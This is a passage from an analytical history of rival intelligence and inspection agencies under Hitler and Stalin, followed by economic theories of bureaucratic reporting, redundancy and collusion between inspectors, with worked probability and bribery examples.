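Suppose an official knows that something is going wrong and must decide whether to tell the ruler. If the ruler accepts the news, the official gains B. If the ruler blames him for it, he loses C. When the chance of acceptance is v, speaking pays on average only if:

v × B > (1 − v) × C, or equivalently v > C / (B + C)

Rivalry's effect on B and C depends on whose failure the official would be reporting. The amounts below are invented, but they show the direction of the effect.

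| News the official could report | B | C | Speaking pays if v is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| His own failure, with no rival | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| His own failure, with a rival ready to take over his work | 1 | 2 | 67% |
| His rival's failure | 2 | 0.5 | 20% |
| The ruler's mistake | 1 | 4 | 80% |

A ruler with competing subordinates can therefore expect them to admit fewer mistakes and accuse each other more. Some of the accusations will be true, but if he doesn't check them, a false one benefits the accuser just as much. He is least likely to hear about his own mistakes, because no office gains by reporting them. Every office may then support the same error, so their agreement isn't evidence that he is right.

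In June 1942 Hitler described how he would have reacted to such news, in a conversation with the Finnish commander, Carl Gustaf Mannerheim, that a Finnish sound engineer secretly recorded in part. Speaking of the Soviet Union, which he had attacked a year earlier, Hitler said that if anyone had told him a country could go to war with 35,000 tanks, he would have said the man had gone mad.

### Three intelligence offices

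Rivalry looks more promising as a check in intelligence, where several services collected information in different ways. The Abwehr, the armed forces' intelligence service, ran agents abroad and hunted foreign spies. Admiral Wilhelm Canaris headed it from 1935. The Security Service of the SS (SD) began as the Nazi party's intelligence service under Reinhard Heydrich and later expanded abroad. Göring had a third service, the harmless-sounding Research Office, which he set up in 1933. It tapped telephones and read foreign telegrams.

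Wiretaps can provide a check on agents, because the person on the telephone doesn't know that anyone is listening and has no German employer to please. During the Sudeten crisis of September 1938, the Research Office recorded calls between Prague and Jan Masaryk, the Czechoslovak envoy in London. The office's evidence was independent of the Abwehr's, but Hitler's access to it depended on Göring, who had rivals of his own and who approved the taps and decided who received the transcripts.

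In December 1936 the Abwehr and Heydrich's services reduced their overlap by agreeing to ten points, which officials nicknamed the Ten Commandments. Broadly, the Abwehr kept military espionage and counter-espionage, while the Gestapo, the secret police that Heydrich also ran, investigated and arrested suspects. The Security Service was supposed to leave military intelligence to the Abwehr.

This agreement made administrative sense, because two services chasing the same spy can get in each other's way. But if each keeps to its own field, the ruler gets only one report on each question, despite having two services. Each side also had less reason to examine the other's work, though the agreement wasn't necessarily collusion to hide anything. It did not last. The Security Service kept expanding abroad, and in 1942 Heydrich pressed Canaris into accepting terms that favoured the SS.

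More overlap did not always help, because an accurate second source is much less useful if the people who assess it judge it by which office it came from. From late 1943 the Security Service's man in Ankara bought photographs of genuine secret papers from the British ambassador's valet, whom the Germans code-named Cicero. Joachim von Ribbentrop, the foreign minister, was feuding with the SS leadership and suspected a British trick, and the Germans made little use of the photographs.

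The Abwehr's network in Britain had the opposite fault. British counter-intelligence had caught or recruited almost all of the network's agents and was writing their reports. To readers in Berlin, agents in different places seemed to confirm one another, but their reports had a common source. In 1944 those reports supported the false story that the main Allied landing would come near Calais. On the most important question, where the Allies would land, r in the earlier formula was close to 1.

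### The reports on public mood

From the autumn of 1939 the Security Service also reported several times a week on what Germans were saying about food, the war and the party. Otto Ohlendorf, who ran its domestic section, relied on thousands of unpaid informants in offices, shops and universities. The reports were often blunt. Propaganda offices, party branches and courts sent in their own accounts of public mood, so the regime had several sources on the subject.

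Ohlendorf's office could be frank because it was mostly reporting other people's failures. Grumbling about rations reflected badly on the food ministry, and disbelief in the news reflected badly on Joseph Goebbels, the propaganda minister. For the same reason, the reports made enemies. They became gloomier after the defeat at Stalingrad in early 1943, and Goebbels complained that they were defeatist. That summer the Security Service replaced them with a series for fewer readers. Martin Bormann, the head of the party's central office, and Ley then told their own officials to stop helping the service, and the regular reports ended in the summer of 1944.

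Rivalry had made the reports candid, but it also gave powerful men a reason to suppress them. Hitler could have protected the reports, but he probably saw very few. According to Wiedemann, he had refused years earlier to look at such a report, insisting that the mood was good and that reports like it spoiled the mood.

### Bormann and the way in

Even an honest, independent report could help Hitler only if it reached him, and this was difficult well before the war. Kershaw cites a letter of 21 October 1938 from Hans Lammers, the official who linked Hitler with the ministries. Lammers begged for an appointment to discuss urgent business that had piled up since his last full report on 4 September, nearly seven weeks earlier.

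Bormann gained power by controlling access to Hitler. He took over the Nazi Party's central office in May 1941, after Rudolf Hess flew to Scotland, and also became Hitler's official secretary in April 1943. Hitler now spent much of his time at remote military headquarters, and Burrin notes that this distance made controlling access to him and passing on his orders a source of power in itself. In civilian matters, Bormann often decided which papers Hitler saw, when he saw them and who could explain them to him. He could then pass on Hitler's spoken reply in his own words, which others found hard to check.

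Bormann was far from fully controlling access to Hitler. Himmler, Goebbels and Speer could still see him, and the generals briefed him daily. But Kershaw, drawing on Dieter Rebentisch's study of wartime government, says that when Hitler intervened in civilian affairs, a favourite with regular access had usually prompted him with one-sided information. Adding favourites did not solve this, because each talked about his own concerns, and Hitler seldom heard two of them on the same question.

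Hachtmann sees faster decisions as one advantage of such filtering, because special commissioners selected from more information than anyone could have read in full. The aides the Brownlow Committee wanted for Roosevelt would also have saved time, but they would have run no programmes of their own. Hitler's commissioners did run programmes, and they chose what to tell him about work they wanted credit for.

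### Conspiracy inside the Abwehr

The Abwehr was independent of the SS, but some of its officers were trying to overthrow Hitler. Hans Oster, who ran its central department, joined plans for a coup in 1938, and in 1939 and 1940 he warned the Dutch military attaché of the coming German attack in the west. Canaris knew about much of the plotting and protected the people involved.

A rival service eventually caught the plotters through an investigation into currency smuggling, which led to Abwehr operations in 1942. In April 1943 the authorities arrested Oster's colleague Hans von Dohnanyi and removed Oster from his post. By then the plotting had gone on for more than four years. The overlap between the services protected Hitler against a coup better than it supplied him with information, but it worked slowly, partly because the military resisted letting the SS look into its affairs.

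Early in 1944 an Abwehr officer in Istanbul, Erich Vermehren, defected to the British. In February Hitler ordered a single intelligence service under Himmler and dismissed Canaris, and over the following months the SS absorbed most of the Abwehr. This removed a disloyal service, but it also put almost all foreign intelligence gathered by agents under one man. The agents the British controlled kept sending reports, which now went to the SS.

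### Rivals who worked together

The regime would have collapsed quickly if its offices had only fought one another. Historians of the 1970s and 1980s often described the state as falling apart, and Nützenadel writes in *Bureaucracy, Work and Violence* that earlier research gave the ministries negligible weight. Hachtmann objects that a failing state could not have fought much stronger enemies for nearly six years while committing crimes on such a scale. He thinks the archives mislead historians because they hold the angry letters from quarrels but little record of smooth cooperation.

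The leaders of the Labour Front and the Labour Ministry were public rivals, but from the mid-1930s senior men from both belonged to an informal circle where they agreed on practical measures confidentially and amicably. Regional party leaders met regularly, heard frank accounts of the government's plans, and settled differences among themselves. Special commissioners caused less trouble in the towns than in Berlin, and local elites already knew one another through clubs and associations.

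*Multi-Level Governance in Hitler's Germany* (2017) reaches a similar conclusion about the regions. Ministries, party bodies and special agencies competed and then cooperated for short periods, and their improvised arrangements helped mobilise people and resources for the war. Cooperation also served persecution. Hachtmann cites research showing that town authorities often introduced harsher measures against Jews on their own initiative, which put pressure on Berlin to follow.

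This cooperation helps explain the regime's effectiveness, but it weakens the case for treating its offices as separate sources. Officials who settle a dispute in private have less reason to report it, and two offices that have agreed on a measure will probably describe its results similarly. Friendly relations in the provinces could therefore keep Hitler's offices from checking one another, even if hostility in Berlin made them distrust one another's evidence.

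## Stalin's parallel inspectors and security services, 1934 to 1953

Joseph Stalin also ruled provinces where officials protected one another. Early in 1934 he complained to a Communist Party congress that local officials did their best to hide the real situation in the countryside from Moscow. He blamed nine-tenths of the party's failures on the lack of a proper system for checking whether anyone carried out its decisions. The party already had inspectors, but as Getty (1997) explains in *Pragmatists and Puritans*, the local party committees they inspected had gained control over who became an inspector.

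### Who watched Soviet officials

The congress replaced the old inspectorate with a Party Control Commission and a Soviet Control Commission. The Soviet Control Commission became the Commissariat of State Control in 1940 and a ministry in 1946. Prosecutors and the political police also watched officials, though both had many other duties.

| Body | What it inspected | What it could order | How it could punish |
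|---|---|---|---|
| Party Control Commission | Party members, and whether party and state bodies carried out the Central Committee's decisions | At first, binding instructions to state bodies and district party committees | Warnings, reprimands and expulsion from the party; it could also send cases to prosecutors or the police |
| Soviet Control Commission, later State Control | Government offices and enterprises, including their use of money and materials | Correction of the faults it found | Disciplinary penalties; it needed prosecutors for criminal cases |
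| Prosecution service | Whether officials, including police and judges, obeyed the law | Review of unlawful decisions | Criminal charges in court |
| Political police | Suspected plots, spying and sabotage, including in the economy | Searches and arrests | Its own investigations, and sentences without an ordinary trial |

The Party Control Commission had unusual reach because most managers belonged to the party. Its regional agents, called plenipotentiaries, answered only to Moscow. Belova, in *Economic Crime and Punishment*, writes that the commission could question anyone up to the rank of minister, and even the secret police.

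According to the Wilson Center, Peter the Great founded the prosecutors' service in 1722 to oversee the Ruling Senate, and Lenin revived it in 1922 with broad powers to supervise officials. The Party Control Commission in turn inspected the prosecutors and the courts. It found that a transport prosecutor in Poltava had taken only six of 53 railway thefts to court, and dismissed 70 of the 120 judges in the Kuibyshev region.

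In 1946 the Ministry of State Control asked for the right to run criminal investigations and send cases straight to the courts. Stalin refused, so the ministry still needed the prosecutors to pursue criminal cases, much as Wallace had needed Jones to pay for raw materials.

### Many agencies, few inspectors

Andrei Markevich's *How Much Control is Enough?* uses the archives of these bodies to study how much monitoring Stalin wanted and why he arranged it as he did. Markevich found that the agencies multiplied partly because of doubts about the inspectors' loyalty. Inspectors who deal with the same managers every day can come to share their interests, and their reports are then no longer independent of what the managers say.

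Markevich's *The Dictator's Dilemma: to Punish or to Assist?* (2007) shows Stalin applying this reasoning inside the party. Local party committees already supervised the factories, but Stalin feared that daily cooperation would turn them into the managers' allies. He therefore had the Party Control Commission watch both the committees and the managers. As Han Fei had seen, a ruler who adds inspectors because he distrusts the existing ones has no obvious place to stop.

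On several occasions Stalin deliberately kept the inspection system small, partly because inspectors were expensive. The Party Control Commission's central staff numbered 97 in 1934, between 15 and 20 during the war, and 41 in 1951. This staff was too small to follow up everything it received. Between July 1940 and February 1941, the Commission's bureau, its governing committee, received 789 reports from plenipotentiaries and made decisions on 83 of them.

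To save money, Stalin also encouraged people to denounce their superiors and colleagues. A bookkeeper already knew which invoices were false, and his letter cost the ruler almost nothing. In 1933, before the reform, the control bodies of the Western Region around Smolensk processed more than 29,000 complaints. But slanderers could also write letters easily, and somebody still had to check them. The old party inspectorate regularly reversed between half and three-quarters of the party expulsions it heard on appeal. People with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the error rate for all expulsions may have been lower, but local committees were clearly punishing many people on poor evidence.

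The other limit on the number of agencies was the risk that parallel centres of power would create what Markevich calls a "chaos of orders". Stalin knew that his plans contained mistakes and gaps, so he let his inspectors intervene in the work as well as report on it. Each new inspectorate could therefore give a factory director instructions that contradicted his ministry's. The director could then ignore one order and use the other as his excuse.

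Each extra inspector also helps less than the one before. If inspectors miss 30% of violations independently, as in the earlier example, a third inspector cuts the share that all of them miss by about 6 percentage points, and a fourth by only about 2. The number of pairs who could issue contradictory orders rises from one to three and then to six. At some point another inspector does more harm than good, unless the ruler lets him inspect but not give orders.

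Markevich concludes that Stalin's behaviour was consistent with that of a ruler seeking the most effective control possible within these limits. This does not show that Stalin reasoned this way. The study also does not cover how he secured the loyalty of the political police, which mattered most to his survival.

### Punishing managers and helping them

Even with a second inspector, a dictator may not know why an order failed. The manager may have been lazy, or the planners may have asked for something impossible, and Markevich's 2007 paper models a dictator who can't tell which. If a factory delivers too little steel, punishing the manager doesn't produce the rest, and sending help can reward a manager who did nothing.

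In the model, the dictator both punishes and helps when an order is important enough that the value of the finished project exceeds the combined cost of the punishment and the help. For less important orders, he sometimes punishes without helping and sometimes helps while threatening to punish later. The help makes the threat believable because it removes the manager's excuse. In March 1934, for example, the Party Control Commission proposed moving 200 tons of sulphur to a chemical plant. A director who still missed his target after such a delivery could no longer blame a shortage of sulphur, so a ruler can learn something about an agent's effort without a second report.

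Markevich tested the model on the bureau's decisions in six years between 1934 and 1951. The bureau discussed 2,146 questions in those years, 507 of which concerned economic failures or offences.

| What the bureau decided in economic cases | Share |
|---|---|
| Help with a threat | 34.9% |
| Punishment without help | 27.8% |
| Punishment with help | 18.2% |
| Threat without help | almost 15% |
| Help with neither | about 5% |

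The three combinations that the model predicts account for about 81% of the cases. The model does not explain the threats without help, which by its logic should have achieved nothing. The percentages also cover only the cases that reached the bureau, which dealt with the harder ones.

Helping managers had a drawback that the model leaves out. An inspector who found cement for a building site had a stake in the building, and managers learned to treat him as a supplier. Officials building an ammunition plant "appealed to the KPK [Party Control Commission] with their needs", one inspector wrote. In March 1936 the commission's chairman, Nikolai Yezhov, went further and told the plenipotentiaries that they were themselves responsible for making sure that decisions were carried out on time, so an inspector who reported a failure now also implicated himself.

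### Why catching lawbreakers taught Moscow so little

Belova draws on files covering more than 3,000 investigations of economic officials between 1934 and 1939. Managers lied about what their factories could produce, sent false invoices to the bank, traded goods outside the plan, overcharged, stole and paid bribes. In April 1934 alone, the managers of a trust that made fire extinguishers used 75 false documents to get 712,000 roubles. Investigators found that banks could take six to nine months to notice such frauds.

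Many of these men were not enriching themselves. The plan might require a factory to build something without providing glass or nails, and a director who waited for official supplies would miss his target. If he swapped meat for the nails, he broke the law but finished the building. Belova argues that even an honest manager could not fulfil his plan without committing several offences, so inspectors could learn little about a manager's loyalty from proof that he had broken the rules. Inspectors could also disagree about whether to excuse such violations. A state farm director openly explained a similar swap to one plenipotentiary, who told his colleagues about it and blamed the supply agents who had proposed it. Lazar Kaganovich, the Commission's chairman at the time, refused to make such excuses for workers who sold tractor parts, and called it common theft.

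The Commission tended to forgive people who delivered results. One director had understated his factory's capacity by more than half so that he could easily beat his target. He received the mildest penalty, partly because he had produced 50% more than the plan required. Such leniency gave other managers a good reason to understate their own capacity, which made the planners' figures less accurate.

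Managers with powerful friends could also escape. The head of a Moscow cheese trust lost his party membership in April 1933 and got it back in September through the food minister, Anastas Mikoyan. He lost it again a year later, after an audit found more than 3 million roubles in losses and embezzlement, but recovered it within two months. Belova thinks his protectors probably needed him as much as he needed them.

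Some of the watchers benefited from what they should have reported. A tyre factory in Yaroslavl sold tyres outside the plan to the city party committee and to the local secret police commandant's office. Both were formally separate from the factory, but neither had much reason to report the sales to Moscow.

Occasionally inspectors tested a safeguard directly. A plenipotentiary from Kursk described how his men went round grain warehouses at night, took a sack from each of three and left unnoticed. His colleagues laughed, but this was a good way to check whether the grain was actually guarded.

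### The quarrel over a "second center"

The plenipotentiaries soon clashed with the regional party secretaries, who ran their provinces almost alone and had to produce harvests and industrial output. In 1935 the inspectors used a review of party membership documents to attack the secretaries. In Saratov they complained to Moscow that the first secretary, A. I. Krinitskii, was allowing too many expulsions. He replied that the Commission's activities amounted to "a second center" of power in his region. Stalin's colleague Andrei Zhdanov went to Saratov and sided with the inspectors after finding that Krinitskii had dismissed 26 of his 37 district secretaries without consulting the Central Committee. This was the system at its best, since Moscow investigated a hostile report and acted on the findings.

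This arrangement lasted only until March 1936, when the Commission passed rules, reportedly on Stalin's initiative, that required plenipotentiaries to tell regional secretaries regularly what they planned to investigate. According to the resolution, this did not limit their independence. Getty calls the claim hollow, and he is surely right, because a secretary who knows what an inspector will examine next has time to prepare for it. Stalin seems to have accepted the secretaries' argument that two centres of authority made their regions harder to run.

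A dispute in Smolensk shows how two agencies could disagree about the facts of a case without anyone settling them. The plenipotentiary, Leonid Paparde, said he had evidence against an official named Reznikov. The regional secretary, Ivan Rumiantsev, asked the political police in Moscow, who said they had nothing on Reznikov, and the local police agreed. Paparde expelled Reznikov from the party anyway. At a party meeting in March 1937, Paparde and Rumiantsev argued mainly about who had the right to expel him. Rumiantsev finally had the regional committee expel Reznikov as well, to show that the decision was his.

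Stalin broke the regional secretaries' power by force that summer. The police arrested Rumiantsev in June, and Paparde became acting second secretary of the region. They arrested Paparde the following January, and a court sentenced him to death in August 1938 after a 15-minute trial. The charges concerned his earlier work in Siberia and had little to do with Smolensk.

Getty argues that the Commission had effectively ceased to work as an inspectorate by 1938. New members took over in 1939, but its agents had to fit their work around that of the regional committees, and they seem to have lost the power to give direct orders. Markevich describes a relative decline, followed by a partial recovery after Stalin intervened in 1939. The Commission was still active in 1948, when it investigated Polina Zhemchuzhina, the wife of Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov. The two accounts are largely compatible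 if the Commission lost its independent power in the provinces but remained useful to Stalin in Moscow. Getty concludes from its failure that Stalin could govern the way he wanted only by force.

### Checking the political police

Stalin could not rely on the Party Control Commission to watch the political police, partly because he let one man run both. The Commission had the right to question policemen, but this was of little use after September 1936, when Stalin also put its chairman, Yezhov, in charge of the NKVD, the commissariat that included the political police.

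Before Yezhov replaced Genrikh Yagoda, he had supervised the police on the party's behalf but had never been Yagoda's deputy. He had overseen their inquiry into the murder of the Leningrad party leader Sergei Kirov in December 1934, among other work, which gave him detailed knowledge of Yagoda's work and its faults. In August 1938 Stalin used a more direct version of the same method when he made Lavrentiy Beria, the party leader in Georgia, Yezhov's first deputy. In November he gave Beria Yezhov's job. Both former chiefs were executed by firing squad, Yagoda in 1938 and Yezhov in 1940.

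A deputy who hopes to succeed his chief has a reason to look for the chief's failings and report them. He also sees files and meets staff that an outside inspector may not. But he gains from finding guilt, so the ruler learns more about the chief's mistakes than about his successes. The check ends when the deputy takes over, because he brings in his own people and has no rival inside the service. After becoming chief, Beria removed many of Yezhov's officers and promoted men he had worked with in Georgia and elsewhere in the Caucasus.

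Stalin also divided the service. In February 1941 he took state security, which included foreign intelligence and counterintelligence, away from Beria's commissariat and gave it to Vsevolod Merkulov. Military counterintelligence went to the defence and naval commissariats. He reunited most of these functions in July, a month after the German invasion, and separated them again in April 1943. Military counterintelligence then became SMERSH, short for "death to spies", under Viktor Abakumov. It belonged to the defence commissariat, which Stalin headed, so Abakumov reported directly to him, not through Beria. Its officers worked inside army units, as security officers later did in Saddam Hussein's Iraq.

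The two services created by the 1941 division were less independent of each other than they looked on paper, because Merkulov had been Beria's close associate for years. The 1943 arrangement gave Stalin a more independent source. Abakumov had also served under Beria, but he now had his own force and a direct line to Stalin, and he could gain by reporting things that Beria would have preferred to keep quiet. Still, each service mostly kept to its own field, so Stalin could rarely check one's reports against another's, as with the Abwehr and the SS after their agreement. The division was more effective at protecting Stalin, since no one subordinate controlled all of the police, the spies and the officers watching the army.

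In 1946 Abakumov replaced Merkulov as minister of state security and took over military counterintelligence again. In 1951 one of his investigators, Mikhail Ryumin, wrote a letter accusing him of suppressing evidence of a plot by doctors to kill Soviet leaders. The letter got past every gatekeeper to Stalin, who was eager to act on it. He had Abakumov arrested, and the police spent much of the next two years extracting confessions to the plot. In April 1953, a month after Stalin died, the government admitted that the plot had never existed.

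### The warnings before June 1941

Stalin rarely had two services reporting separately on the same important question, but he did in the months before the German invasion. Merkulov's state security had agents in Berlin, including Harro Schulze-Boysen in the air ministry and Arvid Harnack in the economics ministry. Military intelligence, under General Filipp Golikov, had a source in the German foreign ministry and another in Tokyo, Richard Sorge, a German journalist close to the German ambassador.

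Hitler signed the order to prepare the invasion on 18 December 1940. Some of the main reports that followed were these:

| Date | Service | What it reported |
|---|---|---|
| 29 December 1940 | Military intelligence, from Berlin | Hitler had ordered preparations for war, which would begin in March |
| 20 March 1941 | Military intelligence, summary by Golikov | Several possible German plans of attack, with dates between mid-May and mid-June |
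| 5 May | Military intelligence | 103 to 107 German divisions near the Soviet border, up from 70 two months earlier |
| About 1 June | Military intelligence, from Sorge | War would begin around 15 June |
| 17 June | State security, from the air ministry | Preparations were complete and an attack could come at any time |

Golikov's March summary contained excellent material, including one plan for three army groups to advance on Leningrad, Moscow and Kiev. It named the three field marshals who later led those advances, but matched them with the wrong cities. Golikov nevertheless concluded that Germany would most likely attack only after defeating Britain or making peace with it. He advised treating reports that war was inevitable that spring as disinformation from British, or perhaps even German, intelligence. A reader who trusted his conclusion would discount the evidence above it.

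His figures could also mislead. At the start of June his service estimated that 120 to 122 German divisions faced the Soviet Union and 122 to 126 faced Britain. The count near the Soviet border was fairly accurate, but the service greatly overestimated the size of the whole German army, so it looked as if Hitler still had half his forces committed elsewhere.

Golikov may have believed his conclusion, but he also had good reason to write it. Stalin's police had shot several of Golikov's predecessors. His immediate predecessor, Ivan Proskurov, had lost his post after arguing with Stalin about intelligence in the war against Finland. In the earlier inequality, C was very large for anyone who told Stalin he was mistaken. Golikov still reported the growing number of divisions, which was safer than stating their purpose.

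Stalin believed Hitler would not start a second war while Britain was still fighting. He expected Hitler to make demands first if he wanted Soviet grain or territory, and he thought the troops on the border were there to frighten Moscow into accepting them. Stalin also thought Britain wanted to drag him into the war, so he distrusted the warning Winston Churchill sent in April. When Merkulov forwarded the air ministry report in June, Stalin wrote on it, with an obscenity, that the informant was a "disinformer" and not a source.

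### Why agreement did not persuade him

The two services' sources were not perfectly independent. Harnack and Schulze-Boysen belonged to the same circle, but Sorge and the source in the foreign ministry worked for a different service and heard things from different people. A ruler worried only about ordinary mistakes should change his mind quickly when several such sources warn him.

Suspicion of a common deception changes the calculation. Suppose that all n sources would warn of an attack if one were coming. If none is coming, let d be the probability that somebody is feeding all of them the same false alarm. Otherwise each raises a false alarm independently with probability f. When all n sources warn, the odds of an attack, meaning its probability divided by the probability that there will be none, should rise by a factor of:

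1 / (d + (1 − d) × fⁿ)

As n grows, the last term shrinks towards zero and the factor approaches 1/d. A ruler who puts d at 20% can therefore never multiply the odds by more than five, however many sources agree. The table uses two invented figures, a 5% starting chance of attack and an f of 30%.

| Sources that all warn | Chance of attack if d is 0 | Chance of attack if d is 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 11% |
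| 2 | 37% | 16% |
| 5 | 96% | 21% |

A sane ruler who thought an attack unlikely and a deception fairly likely could have resisted the warnings, as Stalin did. But Stalin should have asked who could have deceived all these sources at once. British intelligence could hardly have planted the same story in the air ministry, the foreign ministry and the embassy in Tokyo, and it could not have moved a hundred German divisions to the Soviet border. Germany could have done both to frighten him into concessions. That explanation fitted most of the evidence until quite late, but it also implied that Hitler would eventually ask for something, and he never did.

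No office compared the two services' reports and asked such questions. Each service sent its material to Stalin, who compared it himself, as Roosevelt had. But Stalin's subordinates knew what he thought and feared what he might do if they contradicted him.

### Deception and wrong dates

The defence of Stalin is that the warnings looked clear only afterwards. From February 1941 the German high command spread the false story that its troops in the east were a cover for an invasion of Britain, and later it encouraged rumours of an ultimatum. State security's Berlin station had recruited a Latvian journalist, Orests Berlings, who was working for the Germans and passed on reassuring stories that reached Stalin. Even Harnack and Schulze-Boysen, who kept warning of war, reported that Germany would probably make demands first. Gabriel Gorodetsky, in *Grand Delusion* (1999), stresses this confusion,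 while David Murphy, in *What Stalin Knew* (2005), puts more of the blame on Stalin for rejecting good intelligence.

Agents also repeatedly predicted war on dates that passed quietly, in March, in May and in the middle of June, which naturally made the next warning harder to trust. But a wrong date did not always mean a bad source. Hitler had first wanted his forces ready by 15 May and settled on 22 June only at the end of April, so an agent who reported the May date in March could have been accurately passing on what German officers believed.

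This reply explains Stalin's uncertainty better than it explains why he did so little. A ruler who sees a one in five chance of invasion would normally put his army on alert, because being caught unprepared would do far more harm than a needless alert. But Stalin feared that an alert would itself bring on the war, as mobilisation had in 1914. He allowed some reinforcements to move west but repeatedly refused to let his generals bring the frontier forces to full readiness. Late on 21 June, after a German deserter had crossed the border with a warning, he approved an order warning commanders of a possible attack over the next two days and instructing them not to respond to provocations. Many units had not received it when the Germans attacked before dawn.

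## Theories of duplicate agencies, 1965 to 2004

General Golikov sent Stalin accurate reports but attached the conclusions Stalin wanted. In the 1960s two American economists, Gordon Tullock and Anthony Downs, explained why officials in any large organisation tend to do something similar, even when they are unlikely to be killed for giving bad news. Over the next four decades other scholars worked out when a second agency would correct the problem and when it would make things worse. Their answers depend mostly on what the agencies want and whether they can make deals with each other.

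### How reports change on the way up

Tullock had worked in the American Foreign Service for nine years, and Econlib traces part of his theory to that experience. In *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965) he described officials as ambitious people who get ahead by pleasing their superiors. He named one chapter after the children's game in which a whispered message changes as it passes along a line. The distortion is worse among officials, because each can gain from changing the message in a particular direction.

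In *Inside Bureaucracy*, Downs (1967) argued that officials reporting to their superiors exaggerate what reflects well on them and play down what doesn't. They have plenty of chances to do this, because a ruler can't read everything his clerks write. Each level has to summarise the reports it receives and choose what to leave out.

Small changes at each level add up. If six officials in a row each lose or alter a tenth of the important facts, only 53% reach the top intact (0.9⁶). If each passes on half of what he receives, less than 2% gets through.

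Downs considered several remedies for biased reports. A superior can correct for the bias he expects, which he often knows well because he once wrote such reports. This works badly if subordinates exaggerate by different amounts, since he will then discount the honest reports too. He can skip levels and talk to people near the bottom, or require reports in a fixed form that leaves officials little room to rephrase them. He can also give officials overlapping responsibilities, so that anyone who slants a report has to worry that a colleague's version will expose him.

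Overlap can also preserve facts that a single chain of officials would lose. If two separate chains of six officials lose facts independently, 78% of facts reach the top through at least one chain, compared with 53% through a single chain. But officials in both chains may drop the same facts because they all fear the same man. Stalin's two intelligence services had separate chains of command, but both chiefs knew what Stalin believed.

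Downs also proposed a "law of control duplication", which holds that any attempt to control one large organisation tends to create another. Han Fei's objection to inspectors therefore also applies to whole inspectorates.

### Duplication as insurance

The political scientist Martin Landau began *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969) with an emergency landing he had been through as a passenger. The pilot told him afterwards that something had gone wrong with the rudder, but he had been able to steer with other parts of the aircraft. Reformers such as Brownlow's committee had treated overlap between agencies largely as waste. Landau replied that governments also needed backups, because a government without any overlap would fail whenever one of its parts did.

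Landau borrowed his argument from engineering. If a part fails once in 100 uses, two parts that can each do the whole job will both fail only once in 10,000, and three only once in a million. An engineer can therefore build a reliable machine from unreliable parts. Landau valued partial overlap as well as exact copies, because an agency that already does some of another's work can take on more of it in an emergency.

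Those figures hold only if r in the joint-failure formula is zero. Jonathan Bendor's *Parallel Systems* (1985) made the argument more carefully and allowed for correlated failures. It also paid more attention to how rival agencies affect one another, and studied public transport in the San Francisco Bay Area, Minneapolis–St Paul and Washington. In Minneapolis–St Paul, a transit commission wanted a rail system and a regional council preferred buses. Unlike a spare rudder, each agency had planners who could find the weak points in the other's forecasts.

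The comparison with machines fails when the parts can react to one another. Unlike an aircraft engine, which runs just as hard when there is another engine on the wing, an official can leave work to a colleague. Officials can also take bribes.

### What it costs to buy an inspector

Tirole (1985) added bribery to principal-agent theory in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, a working paper that he published as an article the following year. In his three-level organisation, an agent does the work, a supervisor watches him, and a principal pays them both. The supervisor sometimes finds evidence about the agent, which he can hide but can't forge. He and the agent can also make a secret deal that both will keep.

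Tirole found that such coalitions can greatly reduce both how hard the supervisor works and how much he tells the principal. The principal can prevent the deal by paying the supervisor more for honesty than the largest bribe the agent would offer. Economists call this requirement a collusion-proofness constraint. Meeting it can be expensive, because the principal has to match what the secret is worth to the agent.

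An example shows what a second inspector changes. Suppose an official has hidden 100 stolen coins and will pay up to 100 to keep the secret. The ruler pays a reward, R, to the first inspector who reports the theft with proof.

A lone inspector will stay silent for a bribe of at least the reward, R. The official can afford that bribe if R is no more than 100, so R must exceed 100 to prevent it.

Now suppose two inspectors have both found the theft and can't bargain with each other. If one stays silent, the other can still collect the whole reward, R, by reporting, so the official has to pay each of them R. He can't afford the total of 2R once R is above 50, so the ruler can pay a reward of 51 and recover 100.

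If the two inspectors can make a binding deal, the saving disappears. Only the first to report earns the reward, R, so the pair gives up just one reward by staying silent. The official can bribe them both with a total of R, which they divide.

| Inspectors who know of the theft | Smallest total bribe that buys silence | Reward needed to break it |
|---|---|---|
| One | R | Above 100 |
| Two who cannot bargain together | 2R | Above 50 |
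| Two with a binding deal | R | Above 100 |

With n inspectors who cannot bargain together, the reward only has to exceed 100/n. Kautilya offered informants a sixth of the sum they uncovered, or 16.7 of the 100 coins stolen. A thief could match that reward for six people bribed separately, but not for seven. Government servants received a twelfth, so deterring the thief would have taken thirteen of them. Kautilya's rewards therefore make more sense for a theft that a whole office knew about than for one with a single witness. A penalty for silence would lower these numbers. If each inspector expects to lose 20 coins on average by hiding a theft, a reward above 80 is enough with one inspector, and above 30 with two.

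The example assumes that both inspectors have found the theft. If each misses 30% of thefts independently, both find it in 49% of cases and only one does in another 42%. When only one finds it, a thief who knows which inspector did can still bribe that inspector with up to 100. A reward of 60 therefore gets the ruler reports of only the 49% of thefts that both inspectors find. He must offer more than 100 to hear of the 91% that at least one finds. With a single inspector, he would hear of no thefts if the reward were 60, and of 70% if it were above 100.

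Tirole also assumes that nobody can forge evidence. If an inspector could forge evidence of a theft, a reward of 60 would give him a reason to accuse innocent people, and competition would give him a reason to do it before his rival did.

### Deals that last and deals made in advance

No court would enforce a pact between two inspectors to take bribes, but the pact could still hold if they expect to work together again. Suppose the reward for reporting is 60 and an official offers each inspector 50, to be paid only after both have kept quiet. In a single case, each would do better to report and collect 60. But if similar cases keep coming, an inspector who betrays his colleague loses his share of future bribes. The two then race to report each later case, and each wins half the time, earning an average of 30 per case instead of 50.

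Let δ be the chance, after each case, that the same two men will face another. Loyalty pays if:

50/(1 − δ) ≥ 60 + 30δ/(1 − δ), which simplifies to δ ≥ 1/3

Two inspectors with more than a one in three chance of working together again can therefore keep a corrupt bargain without a contract. A ruler who rotates inspectors lowers that chance, but he loses what they had learned about the offices they inspected.

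An official can also pay an inspector not to look. Bac and Kucuksenel (2006) extended Tirole's model to cover this case in *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency*, and found that the principal can ignore the danger if supervision is likely to produce information at a low cost.

The same numbers help to show why. Suppose that looking takes a lone inspector effort worth 10 and finds the theft 70% of the time. The official expects to lose 70 if the inspector looks, so he will pay up to 70 beforehand to prevent it. The inspector expects to gain 0.7R − 10 from looking, which exceeds 70 only if R is above about 114. If the inspector already had the evidence, an R of 100 would be enough. The gap between the two thresholds closes as the effort of looking falls to zero. Such a bargain is also harder to discover, because the inspector has no evidence to hide.

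### Two regulators who know different things

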